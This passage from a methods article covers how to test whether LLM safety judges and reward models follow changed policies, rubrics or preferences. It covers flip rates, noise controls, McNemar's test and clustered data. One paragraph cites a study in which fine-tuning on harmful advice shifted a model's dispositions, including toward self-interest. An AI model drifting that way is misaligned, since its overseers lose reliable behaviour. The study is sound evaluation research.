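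The experimenters also modified DynaBench, a benchmark with an average of 13.8 rules per item, by removing the violated rules from 30 percent of the unsafe items and shuffling many of the rule lists. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9 to 63.1 percent, as one would expect if some correct labels had changed to a verdict the model already tended to give. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8 to 59.5 percent. LPG's 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 40,000 examples with constantly varying rule lists, fell only from 73.9 to 72.2 percent. Because the new version combines deletion with shuffling, these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

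Deleting a rule can also fail to reverse the correct verdict. The new label is right only if the annotations name every rule the content violates. One of the dozen remaining rules may also cover the content, in which case a judge that still answers "unsafe" is correct.

### One image under several policies

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench from 265 images, 262 of which appear both with a policy that permits them and with one that blocks them. Under the social media policy, for example, a photo may show faces and number plates but not identity documents. The street-view policy blocks all three. A selfie should therefore pass under the first policy and fail under the second.

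Three vision-language models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a clear face or a bank card. They agreed on 97.5 percent of the answers, and a majority vote settled the rest. A program then applied each policy's rule to those answers to determine the correct verdict, so a change in an image's label can always be traced to the policy.

The benchmark's main metric, the Policy Shift Score, is a form of joint accuracy. For each combination of image and risk category, it measures how often the model gets both items right across all pairs whose correct verdicts differ. It then averages the results over all combinations. A model that ignores the policy scores zero, and one that guesses each verdict at random scores about 25 percent.

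In the table, "familiar" policies are those used to train PolicyShiftGuard, the model that Song and colleagues developed.

| | Accuracy, familiar | Policy Shift Score, familiar | Accuracy, held-out | Policy Shift Score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0% | 2.0% | 51.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5% | 9.5% | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2% | 32.1% | 58.0% | 22.6% |
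| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 10.8% | 51.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 42.7% | 68.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.1% | 45.4% | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 79.0% | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 73.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

Several models give the right verdict about half the time but get both members of a pair right far less often than the 25 percent that coin tosses would give, so they must usually give both members the same verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-3B does this on the familiar policies by blocking almost everything. But the low scores do not show why a model neglects the policy. Each prompt contains seven policies, and a small model that cannot find the relevant one may judge by the image alone.

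PolicyShiftGuard starts from the two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models and trains in two stages. The first uses 3,000 examples with shuffled policies. The second uses 1,908 matched pairs, each with one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

max(0, m − [u(blocking) − u(permitting)])

Here u is the model's score for answering "unsafe", and m is the minimum difference that the two policies should produce. A lean towards "unsafe" raises both scores equally and cancels in the difference, so the penalty acts only on the part of the score that depends on the policy. Other terms in the objective push each verdict to the correct side of the boundary.

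Most of the improvement came from the first stage. It raised the 7B model's Policy Shift Score, averaged over familiar and held-out policies, from 4.8 to 70.3 percent. The matched pairs then raised the average only to 72.1 percent, because the model's score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 percent on held-out policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 percent on familiar ones. The 3B model's score on held-out policies fell slightly, from 52.2 to 50.5 percent.

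The penalty mattered in the second stage. Training with it raised the 7B model's average F1 from 72.9 to 76.9 percent, while training on the same pairs without it lowered the average to 59.2 percent. Adding examples near the boundary therefore lowered F1 unless the objective also compared the two members of each pair.

The held-out scores hide a serious failure on one of the held-out privacy policies. This policy, for a bank's identity check, accepts only images that contain an identity document or bank card. All the other privacy policies, including those used in training, block images of identity documents. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on only 15.3 percent of the items for the bank's policy, while Gemini-3-Flash was right on 92.0 percent.

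Given Gemini's result, a badly written policy probably doesn't explain the trained model's errors. The model may still pass images that show nothing sensitive by default, or it may not have understood a rule that blocks any image without a document. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 62.0 percent on the same items, probably because it blocks many images under any policy. A default can therefore produce correct verdicts when it agrees with the new rule.

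This failure hardly affects the held-out Policy Shift Score. The held-out split contains only one privacy policy, so two privacy items for the same image cannot differ in policy. The 7B model's score of 70.4 percent therefore comes mainly from categories in which the held-out policies are more similar to the ones it learned.

### Whether the verdict should have changed

The studies differ in how they establish that the correct verdict really changed.

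| | Change to the configuration | Source of the correct verdict | How the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* | Boundaries of the safety categories | Human records of topic and severity | An annotator misjudged the topic or severity |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* | Meaning of one criterion | A language model's reversal, inspected by hand | The response satisfies neither version |
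| *LPG* | Deletion of the violated rules | Existing labels naming those rules | A remaining rule also forbids the content |
| Song and colleagues | Policy for one risk category | Model descriptions of the image and a coded rule | The models misdescribed the image |

The image benchmark has the best estimate of its error. Human reviewers found 95 percent of its labels reasonable. If the faulty labels fell in different pairs, about 10 percent of pairs would contain one, far too few to explain scores near zero. People who judged the images without seeing the labels were right 88 to 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get both members of a pair right about 79 percent of the time, so PolicyShiftGuard-7B's average of 72.1 percent is closer to human performance than it first appears.

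The HealthBench reversals have no comparable estimate. To address this, researchers could show clinicians both versions of each criterion and keep only the pairs where the clinicians agree that the response satisfies exactly one. This would remove reversals that leave both versions unsatisfied. The judge's weakness at grading would remain, and changing the criterion cannot reveal it by itself.

An experimenter can test separately whether a judge understands the reversed rule by keeping the rule fixed and varying the response. If the rule is "fewer than 50 words", a judge that passes a 10-word answer and fails a 400-word one has understood it. If the same judge passes a 70-word answer that it would otherwise score highly, a default is a more plausible explanation than misunderstanding, although the judge may have miscounted. If a judge can't tell even the 10-word and 400-word answers apart,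 its verdicts provide no evidence about defaults on that rule.

A judge that cannot understand a rule may fall back on the standard it learned in training. Its verdicts will then lean consistently one way, just as they would if it had understood the rule but failed to follow it. A clearer or shorter policy may be enough for a judge that misunderstood, but a judge that responds to the words "safe" and "unsafe" may need neutral labels or further training.

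## Control swaps that should change nothing

A judge can change its verdict even when the rule stays the same. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model of the kind developers use for automated judging, gave different verdicts in 6.8 percent of paired runs of an identical prompt. This happened at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. If a configuration swap changed 7 percent of this judge's verdicts, the new configuration might have had no effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports a flip rate of about 5 percent for altered policies, which needs the same caution because its formula does not subtract repeat-run noise.

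A control swap measures how many verdicts change when none should. The experimenter can run the same text again, reword it, or renumber the grading scale without changing what the grades mean.

### Rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests judges that assess AI agents. Each judge reads a trajectory (the record of what an agent did) and a policy with six criteria, such as whether the agent shared user data without authorisation. The judge then labels the trajectory "safe" or "unsafe".

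The paper sets three requirements for a judge. Its verdicts should stay the same when a rewrite preserves the policy's meaning. They should move in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient, which catches judges that ignore the policy. Any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases that people also find ambiguous.

The experimenters used three kinds of meaning-preserving rewrite. The first restructures sentences, for example from active to passive. The second substitutes synonyms of equal force, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moves exceptions from inside the clauses to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default when evidence is uncertain, and the level of risk that counts as unsafe. A rewrite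 qualified only if all three annotators judged all six points unchanged. About 97 percent qualified on the first attempt, and the experimenters regenerated the rest until they qualified too.

Each judge also ran the original prompt three times per item. The main measure subtracts the disagreement among those runs:

excess flip rate = flip rate under the rewrite − disagreement rate between identical runs

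The table gives this rate for the three rewrites combined, and the flip rate when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. The second policy, built from a benchmark's list of risks, is included to test whether the results depend on one text.

| | Identical runs disagree, first policy | Excess flip rate, first policy | Excess flip rate, second policy | Strict/lenient flip rate, first policy | Strict/lenient flip rate, second policy |
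|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 35.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | not tested | 59.0% | not tested |

About 8 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed under rewrites of the first policy, but most of that change also occurs between identical runs. Without subtracting this baseline, the model would look much more sensitive to the policy's wording than it is. On the second policy, it was the most sensitive of the four judges tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least. A control result for one policy therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

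Under the first policy, the rewording with the largest effect was moving the exceptions for DeepSeek (9.1 percentage points above noise) and Claude (6.4 points), and restructuring the sentences for Gemini (10.4 points). In one case, an agent republished material from a public health website. DeepSeek called this safe in all three runs of the original policy and again after the sentences were restructured. When the policy used synonyms or the exception was moved, DeepSeek called the same conduct unsafe and cited the lack of permission to use copyrighted text.

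Some rewrites may not be equivalent. One of the paper's examples replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", and a careful reader could distinguish these. Unanimous certification makes such differences less likely to matter, but a judge that reacts to them may be reacting to meaning as well as wording.

The noise correction may also remove slightly too much. The experimenters took the majority verdict of the three runs as the original verdict, which varies less than a single run. If a judge answers "unsafe" nine times in ten on some item, two single runs disagree 18 percent of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others only about 12 percent of the time. If the experimenters counted flips against the majority, a judge unaffected by wording would have a negative excess flip rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's −0.8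 percent therefore doesn't rule out a small effect.

The noise also changes over time. In a later repeat of the study with the same protocol, Gemini's excess flip rate on the first policy fell from 7.6 to 3.2 percent, and Claude's strict/lenient flip rate fell from 32 to 24 percent. The paper suggests that providers may have updated the models in the meantime. Increasing the repeat runs from three to six changed the excess flip rate by at most 0.8 points, so running the control at the same time as the swap appears to matter more than adding runs.

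### What the strict and lenient policies show

The strict and lenient policies cover the same six criteria. The strict version uses phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions" and instructs the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version uses phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly" and instructs the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

The judges clearly react to the policy. The directional ratio is the share of changed verdicts that go from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one. It was 1.00 for every judge on both policies, except for GPT-5.4-mini on the first, where one of 123 changes went in the opposite direction.

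In every row of the table, the strict/lenient swap changed at least four times as many verdicts as the rewrites did above noise. Most of the paper's figures therefore suggest that judges react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the reactions are comparable. Gemini is a possible exception because many of its replies were unreadable. If every unreadable reply counted as a flip, Gemini's excess flip rate on the first policy would be 26.6 percent.

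A perfect directional ratio, however, doesn't show that a judge changed the right verdicts. A judge that became more permissive about everything would also score 1.00. The 200 trajectories in this test come from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which people labelled each trajectory under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels agree on 150 and differ on 50.

| | Flip rate where the human labels agree | Flip rate where the human labels differ |
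|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Measured against the human labels, Claude made only a third of the required changes, and it changed nearly the same proportion of its verdicts where no change was required. For each of the four judges, between 27 and 36 percent of the flips fell on trajectories where the labels differ, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The labels are an imperfect standard because the annotators did not use these two policies, which may differ more than ASSEBench's two standards do. The judges may also have applied the instruction about doubtful cases very broadly.

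The third requirement is harder to assess from the paper's results. The paper counts a flip as unreasonable if a meaning-preserving rewrite caused it on a trajectory where the human labels agree. Such flips made up 31 percent of all flips for GPT-5.6 Sol. But three of the five rewrites in that calculation preserve meaning, while the other two deliberately shift emphasis, and the labels agree on two-thirds of the trajectories given to this judge. So flips spread evenly across rewrites and trajectories would produce a share of about 40 percent.

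The share also includes flips that identical runs would have produced. But it accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol's entire deduction on the paper's overall Policy Invariance Score, on which the judge scores 0.54 out of 1, or "fragile". The excess flip rates are better evidence, and they show no sensitivity to rewording for this judge.

### Renumbering the scale

A rubric's numbers are arbitrary labels for its levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges treat them that way. On the normal five-point scale, 5 means excellent and 1 very poor. The reversed scale makes 1 excellent and 5 very poor, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The experimenters then mapped each reversed score back:

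remapped score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

A judge that follows the meanings gives an excellent summary a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which maps back to 5. The experimenters also ran the normal prompt a second time. They define the deficit as the rate of exact agreement between the two normal runs minus the rate between a normal run and the remapped reversed run.

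Raw agreement would have been misleading because the two models differ in how consistently they repeat their own normal grades. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade after reversal remapping 80.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9 percent of the time. Gemma repeated its normal grades 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma but only 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

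The table gives the deficits in percentage points for all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, on which exact agreement is harder, so its column is not comparable with the others.

| | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
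| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and exceeds 2 points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Within the Qwen family, the larger model had the larger deficit on four of the five benchmarks.

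Six of the seven judges had their largest SummEval deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency (agreement with the source text). On BiGGen-Bench, which tests many capabilities, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) was among the three most affected capabilities for six judges. Grounding, where the judge checks a response against supplied material, was the least affected. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check an answer against a text. Safety doesn't fit this hypothesis well, because its criteria are fairly explicit but its deficit was the second largest.

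These deficits can include a residual default in favour of certain numbers. Suppose a response deserves a grade of q, and a judge adds b to whatever number it would otherwise give. The normal score is q + b and the remapped one is q − b, so their average is q and half their difference is b. But every mismatch counts equally towards the deficit, whatever its size. A judge with a slight bias towards high numbers may miss by one point, while a judge that fails to apply the reversal may give an excellent summary a 5, which maps back to 1. The average signed difference and the size of the mismatches would help to distinguish these two errors.

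Kim and colleagues mainly tried to remedy this by averaging the normal and remapped scores. Compared with a single normal run, averaging raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, clearly in nine.

Averaging a run on the normal scale with one on the reversed scale could help simply by reducing noise, as averaging two runs of the same prompt does. Kim and colleagues therefore compared this mixed average with averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 comparisons. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so most of that gain may come from the reversed scale rather than from mixing directions.

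Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of direction. That choice changed which system came first on BiGGen-Bench for two of the seven judges, although the benchmark ranks only four systems.

### Writing two configurations that differ in one thing

Both studies show that features besides meaning can affect a judgement, so opposite configurations should share as many of those features as possible. For the bread answers, a suitable pair that differs by only one word is "When both answers are correct, prefer the briefer explanation" and "When both answers are correct, prefer the fuller explanation".

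Matching the length prevents extra text from acting as a signal. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* added irrelevant version numbers and review notes to a policy, and between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts changed. Repeat-run noise could account for many of these changes, but 35 of the 43 went from "safe" to "unsafe", which suggests the additions made the policy seem stricter. A long request for detail could likewise seem stricter than a short request for brevity.

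Matching the form removes the effect of grammar and layout, to which Gemini was especially sensitive, and matching the position removes the effect of order. Besides the relocated exceptions, the stress test included a version of the policy that described safe conduct before unsafe conduct, which moved three judges towards "safe". Instructions about doubtful cases should also be identical, or a general lean towards one verdict can be mistaken for following the rule. The strict and lenient policies differ in both the rule and these instructions, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

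Inserting "not" is a poor way to reverse a configuration. "Do not prefer the briefer explanation" could mean that length should not count, so the fuller answer would not have to win. The word "not" may also affect a verdict by itself, as the earlier HealthBench results suggest. Stating the opposite preference directly, as in "prefer the fuller explanation", removes both problems.

The table gives the remaining controls.

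| Control | Example | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Either configuration, run again unchanged | Random variation between runs |
| Paraphrases | "If neither answer has errors, the more concise one wins", and the same sentence with "more detailed" | Reactions to particular words |
| Irrelevant configuration | "When both answers are correct, prefer the one that names more French cities", when neither names any | The effect of having any instruction at all |
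| Empty configuration | No text | Agreement with a configuration that merely matches the default |

Both configurations need repeat runs because their noise can differ. In a separate check on SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its normal grades 90.2 percent of the time but its reversed grades only 86.6 percent. Using the average of the two rates as the baseline lowered its deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points. A scalar reward model does not generate text by sampling, so its repeat runs should be almost identical. Paraphrases then become the main measure of noise.

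Testing several paraphrases of each configuration shows how much wording alone affects the ranking. If the ranking changes about as often between two requests for brevity as between a request for brevity and one for detail, the swap has mostly measured the effect of wording. People should check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, as the annotators did in the stress test.

The irrelevant and empty configurations should produce the same ranking, since neither gives a reason to prefer one bread answer over another. If the rankings differ, the mere presence of an instruction affects them. For a reward model always trained with a configuration, the irrelevant configuration may be the better guide to the default, because an empty prompt is unlike the model's training data.

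### Whether judges follow an altered policy

The strict/lenient results seem to conflict with *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, in which judges changed only about 5 percent of their verdicts when the altered policies required them to change more than 15 percent. However, the two studies differ in almost every way.

| | *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* | *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* |
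|---|---|---|
| Policies compared | A strict and a lenient version | An ordinary policy and an altered one |
| What changes | The threshold for all six criteria, and the instruction for doubtful cases | The boundary for two of five topics, or for any mention of a topic |
| Direction of the required change | From "unsafe" to "safe" | Towards "unsafe", or in both directions depending on the topic |
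| Items | Long records of agents' actions | User prompts about familiar harms |
| Judges | Five recent general models, four of them small | Ten general models and three safety classifiers |

The distance between the policies explains part of the gap. The strict and lenient versions shift the policy in opposite directions, whereas the other study starts from a policy close to the judges' defaults and shifts it once. If items were spread evenly around a judge's boundary, two equal shifts in opposite directions would change about twice as many verdicts as one. But the stress test's lowest strict/lenient flip rate, Claude's 24 percent in the repeated study, is almost five times as high as 5 percent.

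The number of topics affected does not fully explain the difference either. One of the altered policies tightened the rules on every topic, and the judges still changed few verdicts. But that policy required them to rule against plainly harmless questions, such as a request for self-harm resources. An agent's trajectory leaves more room for doubt, such as whether the user had approved an action, and the strict and lenient policies specify how to resolve that doubt.

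No model appears in both studies, so differences between the judges could also contribute. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* notes that the stress test's main results cover four judges and one kind of policy change.

Judges readily become stricter or more lenient overall when a policy calls for it, but neither study shows that they reliably move the boundary to where a particular policy puts it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either study's headline result. Claude's verdicts flipped 34 percent of the time where the human labels differ and 31 percent where they agree, which fits this reading. Testing it would require giving the same judges both kinds of policy change on the same items, with and without the instruction about doubtful cases, and establishing in advance which verdicts should change.

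## Estimating and testing a residual default

After running the swaps and their controls, an experimenter must estimate how strong the default is and how far chance could have moved that estimate. Both calculations treat each swap as one unit, because its two rankings share the same responses and reveal a default only when considered together.

A constructed example has 400 swaps. In each swap, one answer is detailed and the other is terse, and one configuration asks for detail while the other asks for brevity. The experimenter suspects a default in favour of detail.

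| Outcome | Right when asked for detail | Right when asked for brevity | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both configurations | yes | yes | 220 |
| Detailed answer wins both times | yes | no | 130 |
| Terse answer wins both times | no | yes | 30 |
| Wrong under both configurations | no | no | 20 |

The model gave 800 rankings, two for each of 400 swaps. It got both right in 220 swaps and only one right in 160, so its accuracy is 600 out of 800, or 75 percent. Its joint accuracy, the share of swaps where both rankings were right, is 220 out of 400, or 55 percent. The winner changed in 240 swaps, including 20 where it changed in the wrong direction, so the flip rate is 60 percent.

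These figures don't give the direction of the default, so the experimenter subtracts the 30 swaps in which the terse answer won both times from the 130 in which the detailed answer did. The result is 100 swaps out of 400, a directional default of 25 percentage points toward detail. This equals the gap between the model's accuracy when asked for detail (87.5 percent) and when asked for brevity (62.5 percent).

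With b = 130, c = 30 and n = 400, the standard error of the directional default is:

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √135 / 400 ≈ 2.9 points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 19 to 31 points. It assumes that the 400 swaps are independent.

### McNemar's test

If the model had no shared lean towards detail or brevity, each of the 160 swaps with a repeated winner would be equally likely to go to either answer. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, compares the two counts:

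(b − c)² / (b + c) = 100² / 160 = 62.5

Without a shared lean, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 62.5.

When there are few repeated winners, the choice of test version matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios. The exact version was so conservative that its false-positive rate averaged about 2 percent, when it should have been close to 5. The rate for the formula above sometimes exceeded 5 percent but never 5.4 percent. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, never exceeded 5 percent and had nearly as much power as the formula. For a split of 7 to 1, the p-values are 0.070 (exact), 0.034 (formula) and 0.039 (mid-p). Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version and the continuity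 correction that some textbooks recommend.

The test statistic does not depend on the 240 swaps in which the winner changed, so a split of 130 to 30 would give 62.5 even among 40,000 swaps, where the directional default would be only 0.25 percentage points. A report should therefore give the directional default and its interval along with the test.

McNemar's test also misses defaults that favour different answers on different items and cancel out. Suppose the detailed answer won under both configurations in 80 swaps and the terse answer did so in another 80, perhaps because the model favours detail on scientific questions and brevity on practical ones. The test statistic and the directional default would both be zero, while accuracy, joint accuracy and flip rate would stay at 75, 55 and 60 percent.

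Those 160 repeated winners could also be noise, since a judge that picked at random would choose the same winner twice in half of all swaps. Running the swaps again with paraphrased configurations distinguishes a default from noise. The same answers will tend to win twice again if the model has a default on each item, but not if the first result was noise.

### Estimating the default from margins

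A scalar reward model gives a margin for each comparison, so each swap has its own default component, d. A positive d means the model leans towards detail by default. If the 400 values of d have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√400 = 0.075, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.45 to 0.75.

The mean uses information that McNemar's test discards. A swap with s = 2.0 and d = 1.0 counts as a complete success in the table of outcomes, but it adds 1.0 to the total for d. Margins can therefore reveal a default too weak to change any ranking.

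A few extreme pairs can dominate a mean. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits their influence by ranking the values of d by absolute size and comparing the rank totals of the positive and negative values. A sign-flip permutation test can use the actual sizes instead of ranks. It reverses the sign of each d at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. If few of the random sign flips produce a statistic as large as the real one, a shared default is a better explanation than chance.

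Both tests assume that, without a shared default, positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. They can give different results when the values are lopsided. If 300 swaps have a d of −0.2 and 100 have a d of +0.6, the mean is zero, but the signed-rank test shows a significant lean towards the terse answer.

Once the experimenter has removed the noise, the spread of d shows whether defaults differ between items. Suppose the variance of d is 2.25 across items and 0.81 between paraphrases of the same swap. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a variance of 1.44 between items, or a standard deviation of 1.2. If the mean is 0.6 and the distribution is roughly normal, the reward model would lean towards the terse answer on about 31 percent of items, even though it leans towards detail on average. Some of this spread will come from real differences in quality between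 the answers.

The ratio d/s compares the default with the model's response to the configuration, but it is unstable when s is small. If the mean of d is 0.6 and the mean of s is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, the ratio is 3. But the interval for the mean of s runs from almost zero to 0.4, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to a very large number. The usual formulas wrongly give a symmetric interval around 3.

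A bootstrap shows the uncertainty in the ratio more accurately. It draws 400 swaps at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates both means and their ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but the estimate here is a ratio of two averages. If s is near or below zero in many of the resamples, no interval for the ratio is very informative.

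In that case, the experimenter can answer most of the same question without division by checking whether the mean of d − s, the margin under the request for brevity, is above zero. If it is, the average default towards detail exceeds the average following component.

### Choosing the direction and the items

The experimenter should decide which trait they suspect the model favours before seeing the swaps. Even if there is no default, one side will lead by about ten on average when 160 swaps have repeated winners. Calling that side "the default" produces a spurious effect of 2.5 points. A two-sided McNemar test accounts for choosing the side after seeing the results, but not for searching through many traits. If the experimenter sorts the same answers by ten unrelated traits, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level.

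Choosing the direction item by item from the same data is worse, because labeling whichever answer won twice as that item's default yields 160 swaps for the default and none against it. The labels have to come from other data, such as a separate run with an empty configuration. McNemar's test can then also detect defaults that differ between items, because each swap has its own predicted direction.

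When a pilot suggests the direction, the final estimate should come from new items. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. After a pilot covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two with the clearest changes. For one of these, self-interest, aligned answers fell by about 18 points in the pilot (interval 7 to 30) and by 12 points on the new questions (interval 8 to 17). Some shrinkage is normal, because a behaviour chosen for its large pilot effect probably owes part of that effect to chance.

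Counting flips only among items that the model first got right is another kind of selection. Wang and colleagues defined their flip rate this way when they reversed users' past choices. In the 400-swap example, the result depends on which configuration comes first:

| First configuration | Initially right | Of these, winner changes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for detail | 350 | 220 | 63% |
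| Asks for brevity | 250 | 220 | 88% |

The second calculation excludes all 130 swaps in which the default overrode the request for brevity, because the model's initial choice was wrong. The same model then seems to follow its configurations almost nine times in ten. Multiplying either flip rate by its initial accuracy gives the joint accuracy of 55 percent. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the original histories came from users with different preferences, so the effect of the starting point may partly average out.

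### Swaps that share material

The interval of 19 to 31 points assumes independent swaps, but benchmarks often reuse material. Ghate and colleagues built 165,888 comparisons from 24 conversations, or 6,912 per conversation. An oddly persuasive answer in one conversation therefore affects thousands of results.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample many patients from each clinic. They measure it with the intra-cluster correlation, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. With m observations per cluster and a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth less than its size by a factor called the design effect:

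design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ were 0.05 for the 24 conversations, the design effect would be 1 + 6,911 × 0.05, or about 347. The 165,888 comparisons would then carry as much information as roughly 480 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75 percent, the margin of error would be about 4 points, rather than the 0.2 points obtained by treating all the comparisons as independent.

More comparisons from the same conversations would barely help. With 24 clusters and a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample can't exceed 24/0.05 = 480, however many profiles the experimenter adds. At 100 comparisons per conversation, or 2,400 in all, it would already be about 400. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a similar trade-off in a survey in Vermont. The survey included laboratory data from about 121 patients per practice, because these data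 were cheap once a practice had joined, but interviews with only about 15, because interviews were expensive. For reward models, new conversations are more expensive than extra comparisons from existing ones, but they add more information.

The 0.05 is an illustration, and each measure has its own correlation. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with grouped questions. Accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

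McNemar's test needs an adjustment too. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with their relatives' answers to several questions, uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues. For clusters of equal size, it reduces to:

[Σ(bₖ − cₖ)]² / Σ(bₖ − cₖ)²

bₖ and cₖ are the two counts within cluster k. Suppose the 400 swaps came from 20 prompts with 20 pairs of answers each. In five prompts, the detailed answer won twice in every swap. In each of the other 15, the detailed answer won twice in two swaps and the terse answer won twice in two others. The totals are still 130 and 30, but the adjusted statistic is 100² / (5 × 20²) = 5.0, down from 62.5. The directional default is still 25 points, with an interval of about 4 to 46. The entire default comes from five prompts, so a different selection of prompts might have shown a much smaller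 one.

A cluster bootstrap handles the same problem for any measure. The analyst draws whole prompts or conversations with replacement, keeps all the swaps for each, and recalculates the measure. Kaplan used this method for questions with six paraphrases each, resampling the questions 10,000 times and keeping each question's paraphrases together. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few clusters, such as 24.

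Kaplan also checked the intervals on cases where the true difference was zero, because both samples came from the same model answering the same questions. For self-interest, the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected. An experimenter can do the same check by comparing two runs of one swap. It covers the noise between runs but not the choice of prompts.

### Prompts and configurations as crossed factors

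Configurations create a second kind of cluster. If four pairs of opposite configurations each apply to 100 prompts, every prompt appears four times and every configuration pair 100 times. One badly balanced pair, such as a strong request for detail against a weak one for brevity, distorts 100 swaps. A mixed model with crossed effects gives prompts and configuration pairs separate terms:

d(p, c) = δ + u(p) + v(c) + e(p, c)

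The average default is δ. The term u is the deviation of prompt p, v is the deviation of configuration pair c, and e is whatever remains. The model estimates the variance of each term. With P prompts and C configuration pairs, the standard error of the average default is:

√[σᵤ²/P + σᵥ²/C + σₑ²/(P × C)]

More prompts reduce the first and last terms but leave the second unchanged. In the table, the standard deviations are 1.0 for prompts, 0.4 for configuration pairs and 1.2 for the rest.

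| Prompts | Configuration pairs | Standard error | Standard error if all swaps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
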